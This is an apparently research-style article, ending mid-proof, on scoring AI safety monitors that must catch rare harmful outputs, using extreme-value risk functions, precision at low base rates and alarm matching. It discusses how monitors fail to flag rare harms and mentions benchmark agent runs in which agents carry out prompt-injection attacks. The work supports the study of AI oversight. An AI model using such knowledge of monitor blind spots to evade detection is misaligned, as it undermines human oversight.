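# Tail-weighted risk functions for judging safety classifiers that must catch rare harmful outputs

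## Why ordinary error rates fail when harmful outputs are rare

A safety classifier, or monitor, checks an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activations and flags those it classifies as harmful. Companies run these classifiers on chatbot and AI agent traffic, sometimes to block an answer before it reaches the user and sometimes to select conversations for human review. Nearly all of this traffic is harmless, which makes a classifier's quality hard to measure, because the usual error measures suit problems in which harmful and harmless cases are both common.

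Statisticians who study floods and storms have long had the same problem. Their field, extreme value theory, deals with very large and very rare events and has produced risk functions (formulas that turn a classifier's mistakes into one number) for rare targets. Legrand, Naveau and Oesting (2021), in *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes*, proposed a way to compare how well classifiers catch extremes and tested it on river discharges in the Danube basin. It is unclear whether their approach carries over to AI monitors, whose targets may be far rarer in use than in the data used to develop them.

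### From a score to an alarm

Most classifiers produce a score, then raise an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. Its classifier reads a user's request, with or without the assistant's reply, and scores it from 0 to 1 on each of the 14 categories of harm in its policy, such as fraud, self-harm and biological weapons. It flags the item if any score reaches 0.5. The operator can change this threshold, and raising it reduces both true and false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses the same approach for AI agents, which act through tools such as email. A monitor rates the agent's steps for suspicion from 1 to 10, and the operator sets the threshold according to how many false alarms human reviewers have time to check.

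Once a threshold is set, every output has one of four outcomes. A harmful output is a hit if the classifier raises an alarm and a miss if it doesn't. A harmless output is a false alarm if the classifier raises an alarm and a correct silence if it doesn't.

Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Each is calculated from only one class, so neither depends on the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are harmful. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, does depend on the base rate.

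### Ten million outputs, one hundred of them harmful

Suppose a service produces 10 million outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and screens them with a classifier that has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. These numbers are illustrative but plausible. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of classifiers guarding Anthropic's Claude models so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Almost all such traffic is presumably harmless, so these figures should be close to false-alarm rates.

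OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. These figures measure distress in users, not harmful outputs, so they give only a sense of scale. The example's base rate of 1 in 100,000 is a tenth of the lower estimate.

The classifier catches 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and misses 10. It also wrongly flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless outputs, which brings its errors to about 10,010. Its accuracy, the share of outputs it handles correctly, is 99.90%. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, is only 0.9%, because just 90 of the roughly 10,090 flagged outputs are harmful. A reviewer therefore has to open about 112 flagged outputs, on average, to find a harmful one.

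This classifier may be excellent for a team that can read ten thousand items, since it cuts the number of outputs to review a thousandfold and keeps 90 of the 100 harmful ones. But it may be intolerable for automatic blocking. Accuracy doesn't help us judge whether it suits either use, and it is even less helpful when we add two trivial classifiers to the comparison, one that never raises an alarm and one that always does.

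| Classifier | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Error rate | Error rate ÷ event probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working classifier | 90 | 10 | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 0.1001% | 100.1 |
| Never-alarm | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Always-alarm | 100 | 0 | 9,999,900 | 0 | 99.999% | 99,999 |

The never-alarm classifier catches no harmful outputs, yet its error rate is one hundredth of the other classifier's. Its accuracy is 99.999% and gets closer to 100% as harmful outputs become rarer.

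Plain error fails here because it counts a miss and a false alarm equally. Clémençon and Sabourin (2026), in *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails*, restate the textbook consequence that the classifier with the lowest possible error rate raises an alarm only when the probability of harm, given everything it can observe, is at least one half. In the example, a harmful output is 900 times more likely than a harmless one to set off an alarm (90% against 0.1%). But the odds of harm before the alarm were 1 to 99,999, so even this strong evidence raises the probability of harm only to just under 1%. Plain error is therefore lowest if the classifier never raises an alarm.

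One obvious repair is to divide the error rate by p, the probability that an output is harmful, so that the result no longer shrinks merely because harm is rare. The last column of the table shows the results. The never-alarm classifier now scores 1 whatever the base rate. The always-alarm classifier scores (1 − p)/p, which grows without limit as p falls, reaching 99,999 at 1 in 100,000 and about a million at 1 in a million. Legrand and colleagues, who call the two classifiers "always optimistic" and "crying wolf", object that both are useless and that nothing justifies a strong preference for one over the other. The working classifier also does badly, scoring a hundred times worse than the never-alarm classifier.

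A classifier that flags everything may be worse than one that flags nothing, since somebody has to read ten million flags. If so, the formula should include reviewers' time as an explicit term, rather than letting it enter by accident through the base rate. Legrand and colleagues instead divide the errors by the probability that an event or an alarm occurs, which excludes cases where the classifier correctly raises no alarm.

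### Test sets in which harm is common

Developers rarely meet these difficulties in their own test results, because harmful cases are much more common in their test sets than in deployment. Across the ten public benchmark sets that Ovalle and colleagues used, 46% of requests (2,574 of 5,582) and 44% of responses (3,331 of 7,650) were harmful. Pramod and colleagues built a set of 2,828 agent runs for prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in data that the agent reads), and the agent carries out the attack in two thirds of them.

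At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a labeller would have to read about 100,000 randomly drawn outputs to find a single harmful one, so developers write, generate or select the harmful examples instead. OpenAI picks test conversations that are highly likely to provoke bad responses, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

What can such a test establish about deployment? If recall and the false-alarm rate carry over, precision at any base rate follows from a formula that *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict bad behaviour, also uses:

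precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The working classifier above has a precision of 99.9% on a test set where half the outputs are harmful. The same classifier's precision falls to 90% at a base rate of 1%, 47% at 0.1%, 8% at 0.01%, and 0.9% at the example's rate of 1 in 100,000. Its F1 score, a common single-number summary that averages precision and recall, falls from 0.95 to 0.02 over the same range, which is why Pramod and colleagues drop it.

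Published results also show precision falling when harmful text is rare. In *SITO*, a study commissioned by the software company ImproveIT Solutions, Tuzhykov (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on six kinds of harm, including romance scams and bullying. On English test sets that were about half harmful, precision ranged from 95.7% to 100%. At an assumed base rate of 1%, Tuzhykov's cautious lower bounds on precision ranged from 8% to 20%.

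The bounds are that low partly because the test was small. The service raised no false alarms in three of the six categories, but each had only a little over a hundred harmless English cases. No false alarms in so few cases is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Distinguishing a 0.1% rate from a 1% rate takes thousands of harmless cases, and test sets built mostly to measure recall usually don't have that many.

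*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) starts from a different metric, AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless run. One detector reached a respectable 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of runs and the threshold was aimed at 80% recall, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every attack caught. When attacks made up 0.1% of runs, precision fell to 0.004.

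This arithmetic assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate carry over from the test to production, which is doubtful. The false-alarm rate depends on which harmless outputs the classifier receives. In Tuzhykov's data, across all languages, the service flagged 10 of 171 harmless messages that differed from a harmful one by a small edit, and none of 99 unrelated everyday messages. A test set will therefore overstate the false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic if it is full of near misses, and understate it if it contains only everyday messages. Ovalle and colleagues advise users to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, because false-alarm rates in production may differ from those in the test.

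Good performance at a lenient threshold also does not imply good performance at a strict one. Ovalle and colleagues compared their classifier, Iris Content Guard, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge. At default settings, the two had similar F1 scores on harmful requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. DeepSeek caught 87.3% when the limit was 10%, so halving the limit cut its recall by nearly half. Even the 5% limit is fifty times the false-alarm rate in the worked example.

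Training data introduce a related distortion. Suppose half the outputs in a classifier's training data are harmful, and its scores are correct probabilities for those data. An output that scores 0.5 is then equally likely to be harmful or harmless in the training data. In deployment, where 1 in 100,000 outputs is harmful, the same output has a 1 in 100,000 probability of being harmful. Even a score of 0.999 corresponds to a probability of about 1%.

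### Severity as a quantity with a tail

A yes-or-no label puts a crude insult and a workable weapon recipe in the same class. Extreme value theory instead starts from a quantity, in this case severity, a graded measure of how harmful an output is. The label then records whether severity exceeds some level u, and a higher u picks out a rarer and worse set of outputs. Legrand and colleagues give the example of hurricanes, which are category 4 or 5 when wind speed exceeds 130 mph and category 5 when it exceeds 156 mph.

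The tail of a quantity's distribution describes how likely the quantity is to exceed high levels. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that flexible machine-learning models do well where training data are dense, but they assume almost nothing about how the data arise, so their behaviour where data are missing is arbitrary. Data-driven weather models, for instance, perform worse than physical models on record-breaking weather. Extreme value theory adds a mild assumption about the shape of the tail. Under weak conditions, the amounts by which a quantity exceeds a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has one parameter for scale and another for the heaviness of the tail. An analyst can fit both parameters to the moderately large values in a sample and then estimate the probability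 of values larger than any in the sample.

For heavy tails, the assumption is called regular variation. It means that the probability of exceeding a severity level u falls as a power of u, up to a slowly changing factor. More precisely, for any fixed multiple t, the ratio P(severity > t·u) / P(severity > u) approaches t^(−α) as u grows. A smaller α, called the tail index, means a heavier tail. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, in which P(severity > u) = u^(−α) for every u ≥ 1.

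| Level u | Tail index α = 1 | Tail index α = 2 | Tail index α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With α = 2, doubling the level always divides the tail probability by four, whether the step is from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. But for an exponential distribution with tail probability e^(−u), doubling the level u from 5 to 10 divides the probability by about 148, and doubling it from 10 to 20 divides it by about 22,000. The factor keeps growing as the level rises, so the exponential tail does not vary regularly.

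Because the ratio is constant, we can extrapolate to severities beyond those in the sample. Suppose reviewers grade 20,000 outputs and find 20 with severity above 10, of which 5 are above 20. That one-in-four ratio suggests α = 2, so the chance of exceeding level 100 should be about 1 in 100,000, although the sample probably contains no such output. But this estimate is fragile. If α were 3, the reviewers would expect two or three outputs above level 20, so finding five would not be very surprising, yet the chance of exceeding level 100 would be 1 in a million.

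The results of Legrand and colleagues describe the limit as the level rises without bound, so they apply only to nested events whose probability falls towards zero. Nested means that every event at a high level is also an event at every lower level. Legrand and colleagues require the same consistency of the classifier. For example, a forecaster who predicts a category 5 hurricane must also predict, on the same evidence, a hurricane of at least category 4.

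A single harm label defines one event with a fixed probability, so there is no level to raise to make the event rarer. An analyst can still count the errors at that one level and divide them by whatever quantity seems sensible, but theorems about limits don't apply. Raising the threshold on the classifier's score doesn't solve this, because it makes alarms rarer but leaves harm as common as before. The 14 categories of Iris Content Guard are kinds of harm, not degrees. The test set that Ovalle and colleagues built has four grades, from clearly harmless through two grey areas to clearly harmful, but these measure how clear a case is as much as how bad it is, and the scoring merges them into two classes.

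Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) produced graded labels in *Who's in Charge?*, rating 1.5 million conversations with Claude as none, mild, moderate or severe for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions. For distorted beliefs, leaving a small factual error uncorrected is mild and confirming a delusion is severe. In Anthropic's summary of the work, about 1 conversation in 60 was mild, 1 in 245 moderate and 1 in 1,300 severe. Cumulatively, about 1 in 206 was moderate or worse and about 1 in 46 was mild or worse.

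This scale has the right kind of structure, but it covers too little. Its rarest grade occurs about 1 time in 1,300, which is far more common than the event in the worked example. Its grades are words with no defined distances between them, so they do not determine a tail index. The grades are also noisy because a language model assigned them. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-step scale. Moderate cases outnumber severe ones by about five to one, so if the model graded a tenth of the moderate cases one step too high, the severe count would rise by about half.

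## Proofs: a risk function that ignores correct silence

Fix a severity level u and call an output an event if its severity exceeds u. At that level, Legrand and colleagues define the risk of a classifier as

R(u) = P(miss or false alarm) ÷ P(event or alarm)

or, in counts,

R(u) = (misses + false alarms) ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

Every miss involves an event and every false alarm involves an alarm, so the numerator can't exceed the denominator, and R(u) lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the classifier makes no errors and 1 if it has no hits. The never-alarm classifier has no hits, so its risk is 1 at every level. The always-alarm classifier is wrong on every harmless output and its denominator covers all outputs, so its risk is 1 − p, where p is the base rate. This also approaches 1 as events become rarer.

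| Classifier | Errors | Events or alarms | R(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working classifier | 10,010 | 10,100 | 0.9911 |
| Never-alarm | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Always-alarm | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 | 0.99999 |

The two useless classifiers now score almost the same. The working classifier beats both, which it did not do on plain error, but by less than one hundredth.

Computing R(u) still requires checking outputs the classifier didn't flag, even though R(u) leaves out correct silences, because the misses are among those outputs. A team that reads only flagged outputs can count hits and false alarms, so it can compute precision but not R(u).

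In other work on extreme value theory, Engelke and colleagues describe a risk that counts errors only on extreme inputs, meaning inputs whose numerical representation lies far from the origin. This suits problems where the inputs themselves are extreme. But a harmful output can follow from an ordinary-looking request, so for AI monitors it makes more sense to select cases by the event and the alarm.

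### Precision, recall and two older scores

If R(u) is the share of errors among cases with an event or an alarm, 1 − R(u) is the share of hits. Its reciprocal splits into two familiar pieces:

1 ÷ (1 − R(u)) = (hits + false alarms) ÷ hits + (hits + misses) ÷ hits − 1 = 1 ÷ precision + 1 ÷ recall − 1

For the working classifier this comes to 112.1 + 1.1 − 1 = 112.2, nearly all of it from precision, so 1 − R(u) is 0.0089.

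Weather forecasters have used 1 − R(u) since the nineteenth century and now call it the critical success index (CSI). Its earlier names include the "ratio of verification" and the "threat score" (Stephenson, Casati and colleagues, 2008, *The extreme dependency score*). It was a response to tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published in 1884. Over 96% of Finley's 2,803 forecasts were right, but a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time (Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*). Finley had 28 hits, 72 false alarms and 23 misses, so his CSI is 28 ÷ (28 + 72 + 23), or 0.23. His risk is therefore 0.77, compared with 1 for the forecaster who never predicts a tornado.

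The F1 score is a close relative. It equals 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), and a little algebra gives

F1 = 2 × CSI ÷ (1 + CSI) and CSI = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

F1 and R(u) always rank classifiers in the same order on a single test set, because each rises whenever the other does. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, recommend the CSI form because, unlike F1, it has a plain meaning as a proportion. The rankings can differ when scores are averaged over several test sets. For example, a classifier with F1 scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on two sets averages 0.50, below one that scores 0.52 on both. If each score is first converted to CSI, the first classifier averages 0.44 and the second 0.35, so the order reverses.

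Unlike 1 − F1, the risk obeys the triangle inequality. At a fixed level, R(u) is the Jaccard distance, which is a true metric, as Powers (2015) points out in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*. The distance between two monitors' alarm sets therefore can't exceed the sum of their risks, which gives a rough check that needs no labels. If two monitors' alarms on the same traffic are 0.8 apart, at least one monitor has a risk of 0.4 or more. When alarms are numerous and events few, the check adds little because all the risks are close to 1 anyway.

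### Raising the level

So far this is an existing score reversed so that lower is better. Legrand and colleagues add an analysis of how it behaves as events become ever rarer. The events have to be nested, as explained earlier, and the classifier needs an alarm rule for each level. The simplest rule is to predict severity and raise an alarm at level u when the prediction exceeds u.

Two limits then describe the classifier. The alarm ratio c is the limit of P(alarm) ÷ P(event) as u grows. The limiting recall χ* (chi-star) is the limit of P(alarm | event), the chance that an event sets off an alarm. If both exist and c is neither zero nor infinite, Legrand and colleagues prove that the extremal risk R, the limit of R(u), is

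R = 1 − χ* ÷ (1 + c − χ*)

The probability of an event or an alarm is P(event) + P(alarm) − P(hit), since adding the first two counts hits twice. Dividing by P(event) gives 1 + P(alarm) ÷ P(event) − recall, which tends to 1 + c − χ*. The probability of a hit, divided by P(event), is recall, which tends to χ*. The second quantity divided by the first is 1 − R(u), which therefore tends to χ* ÷ (1 + c − χ*) provided that this denominator isn't zero. The denominator is at least 1, because every hit is an alarm and so χ* is at most c.

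Written as a single fraction, the formula also shows what a perfect score requires:

R = [(1 − χ*) + (c − χ*)] ÷ (1 + c − χ*)

The first bracket in the numerator is the number of misses per event, and the second is the number of false alarms per event. Neither can be negative, so R is 0 only if both are 0. This requires χ* = 1 and c = 1, which means the classifier raises as many alarms as there are events and every alarm falls on an event.

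Raising one alarm per event (c = 1) does not by itself make the risk low. The formula then becomes R = 1 − χ* ÷ (2 − χ*), which is 0.18 at a recall of 90%, 0.67 at 50%, and 1 if recall falls to zero at the extremes. The next section covers this last case. A low risk is also not always attainable. Engelke and colleagues note that an event can be very rare overall but quite probable given certain inputs. If no input makes harm probable, no classifier can have both high recall and high precision.

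If c is zero or infinite, R is 1. Recall can't exceed the number of alarms per event, so it tends to zero when c is zero. Similarly, 1 − R(u) can't exceed the number of events per alarm, so it tends to zero when c is infinite. A classifier whose score has a lighter or heavier tail than severity will therefore look worthless in the limit, however well it orders the outputs.

This can be harsh even on a monitor that orders outputs perfectly. Suppose severity has a Pareto tail with index 2, so that P(severity > u) = u^(−2), and a monitor's score is severity raised to the power 2/3. The score exceeds u only when severity exceeds u^1.5, which has probability u^(−3). At u = 100 there is one alarm for every 100 events, so the risk is 0.99. If the operator sets the alarm threshold at u^(2/3) instead of u, the same monitor has a risk of 0.

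### An example in which the best classifier raises extra alarms

The best available classifier need not have c = 1, even though a perfect classifier must. An early version of Legrand and colleagues' paper contains an example.

The classifier observes a quantity X with P(X > u) = 1/u for u ≥ 1. A fair coin, hidden from the classifier, then makes the severity either δX or (2 − δ)X, where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. At any level above 2 − δ,

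P(severity > u) = ½ × δ/u + ½ × (2 − δ)/u = 1/u

so severity and X have exactly the same tail. Now consider the linear classifiers, which raise an alarm when aX exceeds u for some positive constant a. Alarms have probability a/u, so the alarm ratio c is simply a. The choice a = 1 gives the classifier the same tail as the event. With δ = 0.5, the possibilities look like this:

| Constant a (= alarm ratio c) | Recall | Precision | R |
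|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 67% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The lowest risk comes at a = 1.5, with three alarms for every two events. In general the best constant is 2 − δ, where the risk is (1 − δ) ÷ (2 − δ), compared with (2 − 2δ) ÷ (3 − δ) at a = 1. Between a = δ and a = 2 − δ, 1 − R equals (a + δ) ÷ (a + 2 − δ), which rises with a. Beyond 2 − δ recall is already complete, 1 − R equals 1/a, and further alarms only do damage. (For δ = 0 and a = 2, the early version states that c = 1. In fact P(2X > u) = 2/u, so c is 2, though the stated risk of one half is right.)

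The extra alarms help because an extra hit lowers R(u) by more than an extra false alarm raises it. When X lies a little below u, the chance of an event is one half, so an alarm there is as likely to be false as true, and plain error would be the same with or without it. But an extra hit turns a miss into a hit, which leaves the denominator of R(u) unchanged, while an extra false alarm adds one to both the numerator and the denominator. A change that brings one more hit and k more false alarms therefore lowers the risk whenever k is less than 1 ÷ (1 − R(u)). At a = 1 in the example, 1 − R is 0.6, so the risk falls if each extra hit brings fewer than about 1.67 false alarms, and moving to a = 1.5 brings only one.

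Equivalently, the risk falls if the classifier also flags outputs whose probability of harm is above (1 − R(u)) ÷ (2 − R(u)), which is half the F1 score. This cut-off is at most one half, which was the cut-off for plain error, and it is far lower for a classifier that does badly. The working classifier's cut-off is just under 0.9%, which is why minimising this risk, unlike minimising plain error, doesn't lead a monitor for rare harms to never flag anything.

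### Many alarms per harmful output

The formula R = 1 − χ* ÷ (1 + c − χ*) also holds at a single fixed level if c is the actual number of alarms per event and χ* is the actual recall. It therefore applies to a monitor with an ordinary yes-or-no harm label, for which no limit exists. The results are discouraging given how safety teams use monitors.

A monitor that catches every harmful output and raises c alarms for each one has a risk of 1 − 1/c. If c is 1,000, the risk is 0.999, nearly the same as the risk of 1 for having no monitor. Yet if 1 in 100,000 outputs is harmful, this monitor lets a team find every harmful output by reading the 1% of traffic it flags.

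| Alarms per event | R at 50% recall | R at 90% recall | R at 100% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.182 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.571 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.9950 | 0.9910 | 0.9900 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.9991 | 0.9990 |

Recall strongly affects the values in the top row. The effect nearly disappears in the bottom row, where the values for a monitor that misses half the harmful outputs and one that misses none differ by 0.0005.

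The reason is that 1 − R turns into precision when alarms are plentiful. Precision is χ* ÷ c, so

(1 − R) ÷ precision = c ÷ (1 + c − χ*)

which lies between c ÷ (1 + c) and 1. With 100 alarms per event, 1 − R and precision therefore agree to within 1%. When alarms are scarce, 1 − R turns into recall instead. The ratio of 1 − R to recall is 1 ÷ (1 + c − χ*), which lies between 1 ÷ (1 + c) and 1, so at one alarm per 100 events those two agree to within 1%. Putting both cases together, 1 − R is never more than the smaller of precision and recall, and never less than half of it.

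For a monitor that sends material to human reviewers, precision is nearly always lower than recall, so it determines the risk. Precision matters for the reviewers' workload, but it isn't the most important measure of a system meant to catch rare harm. For example, two monitors might see the same traffic, which contains 100 harmful outputs. One catches 99 and raises 10,000 false alarms, for a risk of 0.990. The other catches 60 and raises 5,000 false alarms, for a risk of 0.988. The second monitor has the lower risk even though it misses 40 harmful outputs and the first misses only one.

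Reporting 1 − R and comparing the values as ratios makes the differences easier to see. Going from 50% to 100% recall at 1,000 alarms per event doubles 1 − R, from about 0.0005 to 0.001. But this doesn't help with the two monitors just described, because it leaves their order unchanged.

### Equal costs for misses and false alarms

Swapping the numbers of misses and false alarms doesn't change R(u). Ebert and Milne object to this symmetry in the critical success index, F1 and most other forecast scores. They compare two sets of 500 forecasts with 5 hits each. One has 1 miss and 5 false alarms, and the other has 5 misses and 1 false alarm. Both have a risk of 6 ÷ 11, or about 0.55. If the events are avalanches, the first set is better because it predicted five of six, while the second predicted five of ten.

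Forecasters act on the same view. According to the verification guide published by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, deliberately forecasting a rare event too often may be justified when missing one would have serious consequences. A forecaster who does this has an alarm ratio above 1, so the risk is at least 1 − 1/c even with perfect recall.

The objection needs some refinement, because the denominator keeps R(u) from trading misses against false alarms one for one. By the rule above, the working classifier's risk would fall if it caught one more harmful output while raising up to 112 more false alarms. For a classifier with a risk of 0.2, the limit is 1.25. The limit depends on how well the classifier already performs and not on how bad the harm is, so two classifiers with the same risk have the same limit even if one guards against bioweapon recipes and the other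 against insults.

Ebert and Milne make two other complaints about the index. They want a skill score to correct for hits that a forecaster would get by luck, which the index doesn't do. This matters little when events are very rare. If alarms fall at random, 1 − R(u) is below the base rate, so at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 luck contributes less than 0.00001. They also argue that a forecaster's job is to match forecasts to the world, so a score should start from the events and measure how many of them were forecast, which rules out any score based on precision. That seems too strong for monitors, because reviewers' time is limited and a team needs to know the precision to judge whether it has enough reviewers to use the monitor at all. The score they favour, recall minus the false-alarm rate, penalises false alarms too little here. Ten times as many false alarms would lower the working classifier's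 score only from 0.899 to 0.890.

A more direct approach is to put the costs in. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, assumes that acting on an alarm costs C, whether or not the alarm is true, and that a miss costs a larger amount L. A monitor then beats having none, on average, only if

alarm ratio < recall ÷ (C/L)

which is the same as saying that precision must exceed C/L. Suppose that checking a flagged output costs $5 and an undetected harmful output costs $10,000. At 90% recall, a monitor is worth running at anything up to 1,800 alarms per event.

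We can use the same illustrative weights to compare the working classifier at two thresholds. At the usual threshold, it has 90 hits and 10,000 false alarms. Suppose that at a much stricter threshold it has 50 hits and 50 false alarms, or one false alarm per hit.

| Setting | R(u) | Cost if an alarm costs $5 | Cost if an alarm costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold | 0.991 | $150,450 | $1,109,000 |
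| Strict threshold | 0.667 | $500,500 | $510,000 |
| No monitor | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The strict threshold has a much lower risk than the usual one. If alarms go to a cheap human check, the strict threshold costs more than three times as much as the usual one. If each alarm blocks a user's work at a cost of $100, the strict threshold is the right choice, and the usual one is worse than having no monitor. Each threshold has the same R(u) in both situations, so an operator can't use R(u) to choose between them.

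Stephenson also considers users who worry more about a very bad month than about the average one. In an example with one event in 30 days and C/L of one tenth, the threshold with the lowest average loss produces roughly 3 alarms per event, while the threshold that minimises a high quantile of the monthly loss produces roughly 7. An operator who fears the worst case therefore has a further reason to raise more than one alarm per event. However, Stephenson shows that if recall drops towards zero as events get rarer, the justifiable number of alarms per event does too.

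### Matching alarms before comparing monitors

We can answer much of this by resetting each monitor's threshold so that alarms are as frequent as events, then computing the risk and comparing monitors. The number of alarms is weak evidence of a monitor's quality because it depends on a threshold that the operator can move.

Legrand and colleagues call a classifier with c = 1 asymptotically calibrated, and they cite a school of forecast verification that works only with calibrated forecasts. Bobbia and Stoev (2026), in *On the optimal prediction of extreme events*, also impose this condition. They call a predictor balanced if its alarm rate equals the event rate, and they look for the balanced predictor with the highest precision. A balanced predictor's precision equals its recall because it raises as many alarms as there are events. As events become rarer, this shared value tends to the tail-dependence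 coefficient of extreme value theory, which is χ* when c = 1. Maximising it is then equivalent to minimising R.

Matching the number of alarms also removes the equal-cost objection, at least for ranking. Suppose two monitors each raise A alarms on traffic with E events. A monitor with h hits has E − h misses and A − h false alarms, so each extra hit removes one miss and one false alarm. The monitor with more hits therefore has a lower weighted sum of misses and false alarms for any positive weights. It also has higher recall, precision and F1 score, and a lower risk.

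This argument works for any number of alarms A, whether or not it equals the number of events E, as long as every monitor raises the same number. Setting A equal to E has the separate advantage that scores can range from 0 to 1, whereas at 100 alarms per event every monitor scores at least 0.99.

The choice of A matters because it can change which of two monitors ranks higher. For example, if one monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful outputs with 100 alarms and another catches 50, their matched risks are 0.57 and 0.67. With 10,000 alarms, the first might catch 70 and the second 95. A team that can review 10,000 outputs would do better with the second monitor, even though the first has the lower matched risk. In theory, an optimal score avoids this problem. Bobbia and Stoev restate a result that the best predictor ranks each input by a density ratio, which is how much more common the input is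 among events than among non-events. For a given definition of an event, that ranking has the highest possible precision at every alarm rate. No actual monitor is likely to achieve it, so a comparison at one alarm rate may not hold at another.

Ebert and Milne reject comparisons restricted to forecasters who issue equally many warnings, arguing that forecasting is "not a handicap sport". They were criticizing a different score, but their objection also applies to monitors that return only a verdict. If a language model answers "harmful" or "harmless" without a numerical score, its alarm rate is part of the product. The objection is much weaker for a monitor with an adjustable threshold.

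Matching the number of alarms to the number of events is also hard in practice when harm is rare. The operator has to know how common harm is in deployment, which is often unknown. If harm is ten times rarer than the operator believes, there will be ten alarms per event, and even a monitor that ranks outputs perfectly will have a risk of 0.9. A coarse score may make matching impossible. If an agent monitor that rates suspicion from 1 to 10 gives its top rating to one run in 1,000 and harm occurs in one run in 100,000, even the strictest useful threshold produces 100 alarms per event.

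A team with a fixed review budget can avoid both difficulties by giving every monitor the same number of alarms, equal to the number of outputs its reviewers can read. The team doesn't need to know the base rate, and if a coarse score produces ties at the cut-off, it can choose among the tied outputs at random. But when every monitor has the same number of alarms, the risk and recall rank the monitors in the same order, and recall is easier to interpret.

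## Proofs: when alarms and events separate at the extremes

The extremal risk R is 1 whenever the limiting recall χ* is zero, whatever the alarm ratio c. Many classifiers that work well at ordinary levels have a limiting recall of zero. Legrand and colleagues call a classifier and its event asymptotically dependent if recall tends to a positive number as the level rises, and asymptotically independent if recall and precision both tend to zero. They use these terms only when c is neither zero nor infinite, so if either recall or precision tends to zero, the other does too.

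The terms come from the study of pairs of random variables, here a monitor's score and an output's severity. Each variable has a cut-off, set so that the same small share of outputs exceeds it. The pair is asymptotically dependent if the chance that an output above the severity cut-off is also above the score cut-off approaches a positive limit as that share shrinks toward zero. In the previous section's coin example, the classifier with a = 1 caught 75% of events at every level, so its score and severity are asymptotically dependent.

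### A strong correlation that fades in the tail

The standard example of asymptotic independence is a pair of normally distributed (Gaussian) variables. Sibuya showed in 1960 that they are asymptotically independent at any correlation below 1, as de Carvalho and Ramos recount in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (2012). Suppose a monitor's score has a correlation of 0.8 with severity, and the operator always raises as many alarms as there are events. Numerical integration then gives these values:

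| Share of outputs that are events | Recall | R(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 56% | 0.61 |
| 1 in 100 | 38% | 0.77 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 0.85 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19% | 0.90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14% | 0.93 |

An output whose severity is u standard deviations above average has an average score of only 0.8u, while the alarm threshold is u. The gap of 0.2u widens as u rises, but the spread of scores around their average stays at 0.6. Scores for these outputs therefore reach the threshold less and less often, and recall falls towards zero.

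Recall falls slowly, and its limit of zero is a poor guide to the monitor's value at any level in the table. When 1 output in 100,000 is harmful, random alarms would have a recall of 0.001%, compared with 14% for this monitor. If the operator accepts about 17 alarms per event, recall rises to about one half, and reviewers read only 1 output in 6,000. Legrand and colleagues call an asymptotically independent classifier as uninformative as the two trivial ones. That is a fair description of its extremal risk, but this monitor is still well worth keeping.

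### Harm that the classifier cannot see coming

A better score might help in the Gaussian example, but Legrand and colleagues also describe a setting in which no classifier can have an extremal risk below 1. Let severity be f(X) + N, where X is everything the classifier observes, f is any function, and N is a random quantity independent of X. Suppose the tail of N varies regularly and is heavier than that of f(X), so that P(f(X) > u) ÷ P(N > u) tends to zero as u grows. Then R = 1 for every classifier based on X, if R exists.

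The proof bounds precision. To keep it short, take f(X) to be non-negative.

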